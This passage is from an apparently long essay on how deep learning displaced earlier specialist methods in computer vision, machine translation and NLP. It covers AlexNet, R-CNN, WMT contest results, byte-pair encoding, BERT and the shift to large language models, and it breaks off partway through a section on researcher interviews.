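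Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built a network, AlexNet, that took the raw red, green and blue pixel values as input instead of handcrafted features. Five convolutional layers slid learned filters over the image, and a "max pooling" step after some of them kept only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. Next came three fully connected layers, in which every unit took input from every unit in the layer below. The last of these produced a probability for each of 1,000 categories.

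Hidden units output max(0, *z*), where *z* is their weighted input, so a strongly active unit still passes its full gradient down during training. Most of the 60 million weights were in the fully connected layers, including 37.7 million between the 9,216 outputs of the final pooling step and the 4,096 units of the next layer. The Toronto team used dropout in these layers, switching off a random selection of units at each training step. Training took about a week on two graphics processors.

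Each entry could give five labels per photograph, and the contest counted an error only if all five were wrong. ImageNet lists AlexNet's error as 15.3% for a version trained with extra photographs and 16.4% for one trained only on the contest's own. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team, had an error of 26.2%. The team combined classifiers built on four kinds of feature, and carefully weighting their scores instead of just adding them lowered its error by 0.8 percentage points.

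The gap between AlexNet and Tokyo was too large to be due to chance. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error rate and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo's. The 2011 winner, which also used Fisher vectors, had an error rate of 25.8%, so handcrafted methods seem to have stalled, although the challenge's organisers had since changed some of the categories.

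### Why specialists doubted it

LeCun had made the case for learned features to vision researchers for years. In a talk, LeCun (2009) called learning the features "the next frontier". Early in 2012 he withdrew a paper from CVPR, the main vision conference. He complained to its organisers about the reviews and said that papers on learned features had always done poorly at vision conferences.

Many specialists knew little about neural networks because their teachers had warned them off. A senior researcher told CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, that when they started their doctorate, the earlier wave of neural networks was dying, and they were told that the networks did not work and were best left alone. The researcher took the advice and "knew very little about them" in 2012. LeCun and a few others were saying that neural networks would sweep away people like this researcher, who recalled,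 "We were the dinosaurs." Roy Davies, another veteran, told Computer Vision News (2018) that the networks of the 1990s had been useful but unreliable, that nobody knew how they worked, and that those who kept working on them became "a sort of underground movement".

Researchers disagree about how far the field had ignored convolutional networks before 2012. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream vision researchers had "largely forsaken" them until then. Jürgen Schmidhuber objects in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that such networks, running on graphics processors, had already won a well-publicised traffic-sign contest in 2011, with half the error of humans. Neither side is neutral, and Schmidhuber's group built the winning network. A vision specialist could have known about that result and still thought traffic signs were an easy case, since they come in a few fixed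 designs.

AlexNet's result was open to a similar objection. Researchers argued about what it meant at the contest's workshop in October 2012. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) summarise the argument as whether the gains would carry over to detecting objects in PASCAL VOC. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one centred object, and the contest supplied 1.2 million of them with labels. VOC 2007 had about 5,000 training images, many with several objects. Nobody had shown that a network with 60 million weights could handle such a small training set and images with several objects.

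In some specialities, the worry about data was right for a while. Alan Bovik, who studies how people judge the quality of pictures, describes the period after AlexNet under the heading "Denial" in *Weeping and Gnashing of Teeth* (2020). Researchers in Bovik's field worked on pictures for people to look at, "not robots", and saw no reason to adopt deep learning. Bovik and Deepti Ghadiyaram published one of the first papers on predicting picture quality with deep networks, but such models turned out to need much more data than the field had. A volunteer can label an ImageNet photograph in a second or less, whereas judgements of quality required careful psychological experiments. Bovik eventually brought deep learning into classes on image processing.

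### Testing the network on other problems

Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley answered the workshop's question with R-CNN, a hybrid system much like those in speech. An existing program, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to a fixed size, runs a copy of AlexNet on it and takes 4,096 numbers from a layer near the top. A linear support vector machine for each class then scores the region. Because labelled data was scarce, the team first trained the network on ImageNet and then continued training it on regions cut from the PASCAL images, which is known as fine-tuning.

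On VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 53.7 and the deformable part model scored 33.4. An Amsterdam system that used the same region proposals as R-CNN, but with features based on SIFT, had scored 35.1, so better proposals cannot account for the gain. On VOC 2007, the part model scored 33.7, while R-CNN scored 46.2 without fine-tuning, 54.2 with it, and 58.5 after a further step corrected the edges of the boxes. R-CNN had the advantage of ImageNet's labels, which the part model never used, but this mattered little to a researcher choosing between the two, because the trained network was free to download.

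Public pretrained networks mattered to researchers who could not train their own. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) begins with a coffee-room conversation in which someone regrets lacking time, skill in programming graphics processors and a large labelled dataset. The group, at KTH in Stockholm, took OverFeat, a public network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and fed its outputs to a linear support vector machine. The scores below are mean average precision for VOC and average accuracy for the others. "Augmented" means the group added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features.

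| Test | Best handcrafted system | Network features | Network features, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 species of bird | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The best system for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its part detectors, and the best for birds used extra labels for the parts of each bird. A generic network and a simple classifier beat them all, but the plain features won only on VOC, the test closest to ImageNet, and needed the augmentation to win the other three. An expert in handcrafted features could fairly ask what the same augmentation would do for the older methods. Another group had also reached 65.0 on the bird test by combining part detectors with network features, which suggests that knowledge of anatomy still helped.

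Chatfield and colleagues compared Fisher vectors with deep networks on VOC 2007. They were well placed to do so because their university, Oxford, had entered the 2012 contest with Fisher vectors. Data augmentation added about three points to both methods. Fisher vectors reached 68.0 with every improvement the researchers could find, while the best network scored about 80 without fine-tuning, and one with fine-tuning scored 82.4. Fisher vectors were also 42 times as large as the network's features and took 120 seconds per image to compute, compared with 2.4 seconds for the network's features.

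Adding the Fisher vector to the best network's features left the score at 80.1. In speech, Gaussian mixtures had still improved a neural system slightly, but here the Fisher vector contributed almost nothing. Again, only the networks had learned from ImageNet, so the test controlled for procedure better than for training data. The 2012 contest is fairer in that respect, because AlexNet, with an error rate of 16.4%, and the Fisher vector systems all trained on the same photographs.

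Some older techniques still helped. Scaling each feature vector to a fixed length before classification, which Perronnin's group had recommended for Fisher vectors, raised the networks' scores by up to five points.

### Ross Girshick and Jitendra Malik

Girshick was one of the researchers who knew the deformable part model best, since he had helped to invent it and maintained its public code. He and his team replaced it with R-CNN, which scored more than 20 points higher on VOC 2007 and drew on much of that knowledge. R-CNN used hard negative mining, and its step for correcting the boxes followed one in the part model. The team also had to decide how far a region could overlap a car and still count as "not a car". They chose an overlap of 0.3 after testing different values, and found that the 0.5 used in the Amsterdam system would have lowered the score by five points.

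Jitendra Malik, who led the Berkeley group, had worked for years on dividing images into meaningful regions, and in 2009 he co-wrote a paper on recognising objects from those regions. R-CNN kept that approach but changed how the program described each region.

In 2014 Girshick, Malik and two colleagues showed that a deformable part model is a convolutional network by writing out its calculation step by step. Sliding the templates over the image is a convolution. Letting a part move with a penalty is a general form of max pooling, in which movement has no penalty inside a small window and is forbidden outside it. Adding the scores of the root and the parts is another convolution, with a filter that is zero except at each part's usual position.

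They then replaced HOG with features from a trained network, and the score on VOC 2007 rose from 33.7 to 45.2. Part templates had added 8.5 points with HOG, but eight parts added only 1.1 with network features, and a model with no parts and a little extra max pooling scored highest. Girshick and colleagues suggest that the network's filters were already acting as parts, which would mean that parts were still useful but experts no longer had to build them in separately.

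### The teams that lost to AlexNet

Girshick, Malik and other famous researchers did well after the change, so their careers are weak evidence of what usually happened. The teams that lost in 2012 are a somewhat better sample because they are included for entering the contest, whatever they did later. The figures are classification errors in per cent, from the organisers' lists.

| Team | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
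|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 26.2 | 24.4 | 18.3 |
| University of Oxford | 27.0 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1 | – | – |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| INRIA and Xerox, second team | 34.5 | – | – |
| Winner | 16.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |

The Oxford group changed methods fastest. Andrew Zisserman, Andrea Vedaldi and Karen Simonyan had entered the 2012 ImageNet challenge with Fisher vectors, and in 2013 they tried stacking Fisher vectors in layers, like a network. By 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman were training convolutional networks with up to 19 layers. They came second in classification at that year's challenge and won the task of locating the object. R-CNN's score on VOC 2007 rose from 58.5 to 66.0 when its developers switched to the 16-layer Oxford network.

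The Amsterdam group of Koen van de Sande and Cees Snoek adopted deep learning in stages. It won the 2013 detection task with handcrafted colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore the results. Van de Sande had also helped to develop selective search, which R-CNN used to generate its region proposals. Selective search became more widely useful while the group's colour descriptors were losing their value.

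The Tokyo team had the most recent success. In November 2012 Ushiku, a team member, reported on a personal page that the team had come second in that year's classification contest and first in telling dog breeds apart, a task the Toronto team had not entered. A year later Ushiku, Tatsuya Harada and others cut their error by less than two points, while Oxford cut its error by 12 and Amsterdam by 15. By 2014 Harada's group was citing R-CNN in its entry. The year's delay may have had little to do with attitude, since limited access to graphics processors, or to people who could program them, would produce the same figures.

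Perronnin's teams at Xerox and INRIA do not appear in the lists for 2013 or 2014, but Perronnin went on to co-write *Deep Fishing* (2015), which applies the Fisher vector's central idea to a trained network. Its method describes an image by how the network's weights would have to change, and this gave consistently better results on VOC 2007 and 2012 than the network's ordinary outputs.

Eight of the 21 members of the five losing teams appear again in the lists of entrants for 2013 or 2014. The other 13 include students, professors and Perronnin. The lists do not show why people stopped entering, which only the researchers' own accounts could explain.

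The arrival of newcomers is easier to see. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Established specialists who did adapt therefore had more competitors, many of whom had never needed to learn the older methods. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) estimates that the number of neural network papers at vision conferences grew 42% relative to other papers after 2012. The two groups of papers were already on different trends before then, so AlexNet's share of that growth is uncertain.

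The ImageNet contest did not last long enough for anyone to slowly build a second reputation on it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error was 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human. It had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task.

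## Machine translation: from phrase tables to neural networks

Machine translation switched to deep learning later than speech or vision, and faster than speech. In 2014 the best systems were statistical, and researchers were just beginning to add neural components to them. By 2017 almost every entry in the field's main contest was an end-to-end neural network. The same specialists then faced a second change, as general-purpose large language models overtook the networks built for translation.

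Statistical machine translation combined separately estimated models of phrase correspondence, word order and target-language fluency, using tuned weights. Its most widely used form was phrase-based.

### Scoring a translation phrase by phrase

A phrase-based system learned from parallel text, which pairs sentences with their human translations. It first had to work out which words correspond, which is called word alignment. The simplest method, which IBM researchers published in the early 1990s, begins by treating every word pairing within a sentence pair as equally likely, then counts how often words appear together. If the text has only two pairs, "el gato" / "the cat" and "el perro" / "the dog", then "el" appears with "the" twice and with "cat" and "dog" once each. The program therefore estimates that "el" is translated as "the" half the time and as "cat" or "dog" a quarter of the time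 each. It estimates that "gato" is translated as "the" half the time and "cat" half the time. In the next round, it therefore treats "cat" as twice as likely to come from "gato" as from "el", and further rounds widen the gap.

The system then collected every pair of short word sequences that matched the alignment and stored them in a phrase table with their probabilities. A phrase could be any run of words, even if it wasn't a grammatical unit. A language model, trained only on text in the target language, estimated how natural the output was.

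To compare candidate translations *e* of a sentence *f*, the system used a log-linear score:

score(*e*) = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ *h*ᵢ(*e*, *f*)

Each *h*ᵢ is the logarithm of one model's probability, or a penalty, and *λ*ᵢ is its weight. Take "el gato negro" and some invented probabilities: 0.5 for "el" as "the", 0.8 for "gato" as "cat", 0.8 for "negro" as "black", and 0.5 for "gato negro" as "black cat". With logarithms to base 10, a weight of 1 for the phrase table, 0.5 for the language model and −0.2 for each word the system jumps over, the scores are:

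| Candidate | Source phrases, in order of use | Phrase table | Language model | Words jumped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat black | el, gato, negro | −0.5 | −8 | 0 | −4.5 |
| the black cat | el, negro, gato | −0.5 | −6 | 3 | −4.1 |
| the black cat | el, gato negro | −0.6 | −6 | 0 | −3.6 |

The third candidate wins because the two-word phrase already reorders the words. If the language model's weight fell below 0.05, "the cat black" would win. Researchers therefore tuned the weights on separate sentences, usually to maximize the BLEU score. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

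### Two trillion words

The language model was the easiest part to enlarge, because it could be trained on text that had not been translated. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) date the "first era" of large language models to 2005, when these models grew large, and draw lessons from it for today's researchers. Google came first in the US government's 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic and Chinese.

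*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described how Google trained language models on up to two trillion words and stored up to 300 billion word sequences. Specialists had developed careful ways to estimate the probability of sequences that a model has rarely or never encountered, but these required a lot of computation at that size. Google instead used a crude rule called "stupid backoff". To score "cat" after "the black", the program divides the count of "the black cat" by the count of "the black". If "the black cat" never occurs, the program divides the count of "black cat" by the count of "black" and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores are not proper probabilities, but the rule approached the quality of a more careful method as the data grew.

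Anyone could copy the rule, but universities did not have Google's text or its machines. The gap narrowed somewhat when Google released word-sequence counts from a trillion words in 2006, and again when Kenneth Heafield published KenLM in 2011, a program that made large language models practical on ordinary hardware. Extra text still helped ten years later. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported an English–Spanish test in which a language model trained on two billion words raised a phrase-based system from 28.4 to 30.4 BLEU.

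### From a neural component to a neural translator

Translation had its own hybrid stage. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), at the research company BBN, described a neural component in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their network predicted each English word from the three English words before it and 11 source words, centred on the one that word alignment had matched to it. The prediction entered the log-linear score with its own weight, like any other model. On Arabic it added 3.0 BLEU to a strong system that already contained a neural language model, and 6.3 to a simpler one. (Jacob Devlin later led the work on BERT at Google.)

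This network needed an aligner, a phrase-based or similar decoder, and tuned weights, but the encoder–decoder, which other groups developed at the same time, needed none of them. Its encoder network turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder network produces the translation word by word. Early versions compressed the whole sentence into a single vector and translated long sentences badly.

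Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a vector *h*ⱼ for every source word. Before producing output word *i*, the decoder gives each source word a relevance score *e*ᵢⱼ and computes

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ

The weights *α* add up to 1, and the decoder uses the weighted average *c*ᵢ to choose the next word. If "el", "gato" and "negro" score 0, 1 and 3 when the decoder is about to produce "black", their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. This mechanism, called attention, partly replaces word alignment, but the network learns it along with everything else, by backpropagation from the translation alone.

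On English–French, the network scored 28.5 BLEU, while Moses, the standard open-source phrase-based system, scored 33.3. On sentences with no words outside the network's 30,000-word vocabulary, the network led by 36.2 to 35.6, even though Moses had extra French text for its language model. Most of the network's disadvantage therefore came from rare words, a problem translation specialists knew well.

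### The contests of 2015 and 2016

The field's main contest takes place at WMT, which began in 2006 as a series of workshops on statistical machine translation and became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016. Philipp Koehn, one of its founders and the main author of Moses, recalled in a 2017 textbook chapter that only one purely neural system entered in 2015, and that it was competitive but lost to statistical systems. In 2016 a neural system won for almost all language pairs, and in 2017 almost all the entries were neural.

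*Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared systems on English talks translated into German, using professional translators' corrections because BLEU could not show what had improved. The neural output needed 26% less correction than that of the best phrase-based system. It had 19% fewer errors in word form, 17% fewer in word choice and 50% fewer in word order than the closest competitor on each measure. Errors in placing verbs, which German often puts at the end of a clause, fell by 70%. Researchers had spent years on models of reordering, so the result threatened the value of some of their most specialised knowledge. However, the neural system's quality fell faster than its competitors' as sentences grew longer.

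In September 2016 Google described the neural system that would replace its phrase-based translation service. Wu, Schuster and colleagues report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that it made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system when people compared their output. The test used isolated, simple sentences, which suited the neural system. Training one English–French model took about six days on 96 graphics processors.

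The following year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which keeps attention but drops the recurrent networks around it. Today's language models descend from this design, which the researchers first tested on translation.

### Subwords and back-translation

The winning neural entries in the 2016 contest came from the University of Edinburgh, a centre of statistical translation. Alexandra Birch had co-written the original Moses paper in 2007, and Rico Sennrich and Barry Haddow also worked on Edinburgh's statistical entry for the same contest. Their neural systems ranked first or tied for first, among systems restricted to the contest's data, in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. Two of their ideas produced much of the improvement.

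The first was subword segmentation, which deals with rare words by splitting them. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. The program starts with single letters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair, joins it into one piece and repeats. If a text contains "old" five times, "older" twice, "cold" three times and "newer" four times, the pairs "o–l" and "l–d" both occur ten times. Whichever pair is joined first, the next step produces "old". The most frequent pair is then "e–r", with six occurrences. After these three steps, the program can write "colder", which never occurs in the text, as "c", "old" and "er". A real system joins pairs tens of thousands of times, so common words stay whole and the network can still spell out anything else. The method gained up to 1.1 BLEU on English–German and 1.3 on English–Russian over a network that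 looked up rare words in a dictionary.

Specialists in German translation had long split compound nouns before alignment, for the same reason. But byte-pair encoding uses no grammatical rules, so it does not always divide words where a linguist would.

The second idea, back-translation, let the network learn from text that had no translation. A phrase-based system could use such text to train its language model, but the early encoder–decoders had no separate language model. The Edinburgh group first trained a German–English system on the available parallel text. They used it to translate German news into English, paired each machine-made English sentence with the German original, and added these pairs to the training data for English–German translation. The English contained mistakes, but it served only as input, and the network still learned its output from German that people had written.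 This improved English–German translation by 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU. Ondřej Bojar and Aleš Tamchyna had tried much the same thing with phrase-based systems in 2011. The technique became far more valuable with neural systems, because they lacked the older way of using the same text.

### From Moses to Marian

Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt's career shows how a systems engineer could move from phrase-based to neural translation. At Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Junczys-Dowmunt wrote a compressed phrase table for Moses so that large models would fit in memory. In 2016, Junczys-Dowmunt, Tomasz Dwojak and Hieu Hoang, another of the main Moses developers, compared the two approaches in 30 translation directions, using United Nations documents. They also presented a fast program for running neural systems and concluded that such systems were quick enough for commercial use. The program grew into Marian,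 a C++ toolkit for training and running translation networks, named after the Polish codebreaker Marian Rejewski. Junczys-Dowmunt then joined Microsoft, which adopted Marian for its translation service.

The compressed phrase table was no longer much use, but the skill of making a very large model run quickly on limited hardware remained useful. Heafield made a similar move, from KenLM to a project that put a version of Marian into Firefox, where it translates pages on the user's own computer.

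Franz Och introduced the standard method of tuning the log-linear weights and led Google's translation research. In 2014 he left for a genomics company. A study of publications would count him as having left the field, but he did so before neural systems had won any translation competitions.

### Koehn and Knowles's six challenges

Koehn and Rebecca Knowles tested how well neural translation performed where phrase-based systems had been reliable. Later researchers have solved some of the problems they found and changed others.

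The two researchers trained English–Spanish systems on between 0.4 million and 386 million words. With the least data, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7 at 24 million words and by 31.1 to 28.4 with all the data, when it also beat the phrase-based system with the large language model. The skills of phrase-based specialists still seemed useful for languages with little parallel text.

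The phrase-based method's apparent advantage with little training data did not last. Koehn and Knowles had mostly used the neural toolkit's default settings. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Sennrich and Biao Zhang changed those settings, including by reducing the subword vocabulary and applying more dropout. Their neural system slightly outperformed a phrase-based one on German–English with only about 100,000 words of training data. The older method had seemed better partly because people knew how to tune it.

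Translation systems trained on one kind of text did badly on others, and neural systems did worse than phrase-based ones. A neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU on law, against 10.2 for the phrase-based one. Neural systems' errors were also harder to notice. Given the German for "Look around you", the neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based system trained on medical text left German words in its output, so a reader could tell that something had gone wrong. To adapt a general system to a new subject, researchers now routinely continue training it on text from that subject, a method that was already popular in 2017. Even the best systems still have trouble with specialised terms.

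Splitting words into subwords had already made neural systems better than phrase-based ones at translating rare words. The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of words absent from its training data, against 53.2% for the phrase-based system. It still had trouble with rare verbs, for example translating "einkesselte" ("closed in on") as "stabbed".

The phrase-based system did better than the neural one on sentences of 60 or more subword pieces, partly because the neural system's translations of the longest ones were too short. Transformers and longer training examples have since shifted the difficulty from long sentences to whole documents. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025), which describes translation models built from language models, reports that whole documents are still hard to translate, probably because most such models learn translation mainly from single sentences.

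**Word alignment.** In five of six language directions, the source word that received the most attention matched a conventional aligner's choice for 72% to 78% of output words. For German–English the figure was 14.9%, because attention was mostly one word off, but the translations were still good. Researchers later trained some networks to produce proper alignments as well, but most translation systems no longer need them. Alignment is still a problem for software that has to keep formatting in the right place, for example in a video game, where one misplaced tag can break the program.

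Phrase-based systems usually translated better when their search considered more partial translations at each step. Neural systems got worse beyond a certain number, between 4 and about 30 depending on the languages, mainly because their outputs became too short. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found that for more than half the sentences in their test, the network gave the highest probability to an empty translation. Developers have since learned to avoid searching for the single most probable output. Some generate several translations and choose among them, for instance by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which predates neural translation.

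### Large language models as translators

The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) called the neural approach dominant in both research and practice. Large language models soon followed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers collected. Most participants used large language models, usually after further training on translation. In the human evaluation, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro won for 14 language pairs, while the human reference translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs.

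In *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, reviews the same results and notes that large language models outscored the dedicated neural services, including Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, in every task. Dedicated neural systems had become the older method about nine years after Google's replaced phrase tables.

Specialists can still build models that translate better for their size. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) reports that a translation model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, averaged 88.5 across four benchmarks, while Microsoft's translation service averaged 71.1. On 64 less widely used languages paired with Chinese, the model scored 91.5 and its predecessor 63.9. The strongest general models, which work through a problem before answering, did better overall, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 91.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash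 94.1. DeepSeek's lead is doubtful because the same model was one of the two judges. With another company's model as judge, Claude came first.

Christof Monz, who wrote the first WMT report with Koehn in 2006, took part in 2026 with a system that involved no training on translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Monz's group in Amsterdam used two commercial language models to translate each text and then revise the translation seven times. A language model compared the versions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders because the model tended to favour a position, and the version with the best record was chosen. Such a system uses very little of a phrase-based specialist's technical knowledge, but building it still requires knowing how to tell a good translation from a bad one.

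### What translation specialists do now

Much of the work of machine translation researchers has moved to the question of how to judge translations. For English–Chinese and English–Russian, the Amsterdam group found that the established automatic quality measures were close to useless for choosing among eight translations of a text. The best had a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, compared with 0.22 and 0.31 for the language model the group used as a judge. The older measures work much better for ranking whole systems. In the Tencent team's reproduction of WMT's 2026 evaluation, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, scored 0.89 for agreement with people, and the best language model scored 0.92.

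Human translations are no longer a simple standard either. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language-model judge gave an average rank of 1.3 to machine translations that people had corrected and 13.3 to translations that people had written from scratch. The judge may favour polished work or penalise the freer choices of a human translator. WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output when it commissioned human translations for that year's contest, and it planned to use no human translations for many language pairs. The contest also tested whether systems could follow a glossary, keep a web page's code intact or reproduce someone's slang.

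The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes many researchers from the phrase-based era. Koehn has papers on human evaluation and on data for neglected languages. Alon Lavie, who helped create an early alternative to BLEU, leads the task on automatic evaluation. Luisa Bentivogli works on making compressed models faster, and Hoang works on simultaneous translation. Hermann Ney, a pioneer of statistical alignment, has a paper on what language models lose when developers train them to translate. One entry translates English into Northern Sámi using the dictionaries and rules of Apertium, a rule-based system older than WMT's first workshop.

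The programme lists only those who stayed, and counts of papers do not show how many people gave up translation. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that papers on neural machine translation at ACL, a leading language conference, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, while papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some researchers who stopped publishing under neural machine translation were probably still working on translation in papers counted under large language models, since the number of teams in WMT's main contest grew again in 2025.

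### A shorter hybrid stage than in speech

Speech researchers kept the hidden Markov model for years after deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures. In translation, neural systems won at WMT only about two years after Devlin's neural component appeared. Aligners, phrase tables, reordering models and decoders lost most of their value together, so specialists had less time to learn the new method while they could still rely on the old one.

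Shorter inputs probably helped. A news sentence has around 30 words, far fewer than the slices of sound a speech recogniser receives, so a single network could handle a whole sentence more easily. Neural networks also came to translation later. By 2014 researchers had graphics processors and free software, and the examples of speech and vision gave them less reason to doubt that neural networks would work.

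Yet the Edinburgh group moved from statistical to neural systems without an intermediate product to protect them. They already had parallel text, a yearly contest with human judges and a precise idea of what was wrong with the first neural translators. Those advantages helped less with the second change, to general language models, because these models come with their vocabulary, training text and most of their translation ability already in place.

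## Natural language processing: when large language models absorbed its separate tasks

Specialists in speech, vision and translation mostly kept working on the same problems with new methods. Many researchers in natural language processing (NLP) lost their research problems as well, because by 2023 one commercial chatbot could do, on request, much of what research groups had built dozens of separate systems to do.

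### A field divided by task

NLP was largely a collection of separate problems. Part-of-speech taggers marked nouns and verbs. Parsers worked out a sentence's grammar, such as which noun was the subject of which verb. Entity recognisers found the names of people, places and organisations, and coreference systems determined whether "she" and "the minister" were the same person. Other programs classified the sentiment of a review or summarised a news story. Each task had its own labelled datasets and its own specialists, some of whom had spent a whole doctorate on it.

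Researchers hoped that the separate programs would work together, with the tagger passing its output to the parser and the parser passing its output to programs that dealt with meaning. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2024) describes such modules as partly a step towards building machines that understand language.

Benchmarks strengthened the division of the field into separate tasks. The senior researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered when the field was so small that everyone knew each other. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it without expecting quick results, and people judged systems by watching demonstrations. In 1993 the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, gave parser builders a common score to improve. Statistical models replaced handwritten rules over the same period,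 so the oldest specialists had already experienced one change of method.

### One film review, from word counts to ChatGPT

Sentiment classification shows what each later step removed. Suppose that a program has to decide whether "This film is not bad" is favourable. In the 2000s a typical system counted words and computed

*P*(favourable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), with *s* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs and *w*ᵢ is a weight learned from labelled reviews. If "not" has a weight of −0.5, "bad" −2 and the other words 0 (these numbers are invented), *s* is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08. The program has mistaken mild praise for a complaint. Specialists therefore wrote a rule that marked every word between a "not" and the next punctuation mark, which turned "bad" into a separate feature, "NOT_bad". If its learned weight is 1.2, *s* rises to 0.7 and the probability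 to 0.67. Sentiment researchers accumulated many such rules, along with lists of emotive words. They often had to revise them for a new subject, because "unpredictable" is praise for a plot and criticism of a car's steering.

Word vectors, which became popular in 2013, helped classifiers with unfamiliar words. A program learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that surround it in unlabelled text, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. A classifier that has learned from reviews containing "bad" can then handle "dreadful", even if no labelled review contained it. But "good" and "bad" also appear in similar surroundings, so they can get similar lists despite their opposite meanings.

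Recurrent networks took care of word order. They read the review one word at a time and update a running summary *h*:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for the current word, and the network learns the weights in *A* and *B*. The summary already reflects "not" when the network reads "bad", so the network can learn what the combination means without a handwritten negation rule. But researchers still designed a network for each task and trained most of it on that task's labelled examples.

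BERT, which Google released in 2018, made most of that work unnecessary. Google had trained a transformer on a large amount of text by hiding some of the words and making the network predict them from the words on both sides. To classify reviews, a researcher added one layer and trained the whole network a little further. The smaller version of BERT represents a review with 768 numbers, so choosing between two categories needs 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 new weights, in addition to the about 110 million that Google had already trained. Someone working on entity recognition could start from the same 110 million weights. A sentiment specialist still had to supply labelled reviews, but little else.

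With GPT-3, in 2020, even those became largely optional. A researcher could give the model an instruction, a handful of labelled reviews and a new review, then check whether it gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word, all without changing the model's weights. From late 2022, a ChatGPT user who had never heard of sentiment classification could ask whether the reviewer liked the film, and then which parts the reviewer disliked, a question researchers had treated as a separate task.

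People still have to decide which sentiment label is right, for instance when a rave review is sarcastic. Opitz and colleagues point to work showing that consistent labels depend on understanding how a text develops from sentence to sentence. But few researchers now specialize in this question. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, used to focus on sentiment classification. He told Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history, that the whole field had turned to generating language and that such questions had become peripheral.

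### BERT and the rush to apply it

Many specialists did not see the transformer as a threat when it appeared in 2017. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that he was on a team that dismissed it as a flash in the pan. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin had not realised what it could do with enough data, though he still considers it the wrong conceptual model of language.

BERT's benchmark results were harder to dismiss. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, remembered people dropping many projects when BERT came out. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, recalled her group deciding to work on BERT because that was the trend. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year.

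Their interviews help to explain this rush. The 26 interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2022 and May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The team found interviewees partly through recommendations and partly by seeking a range of ages, employers and research areas. About 69% worked in universities.

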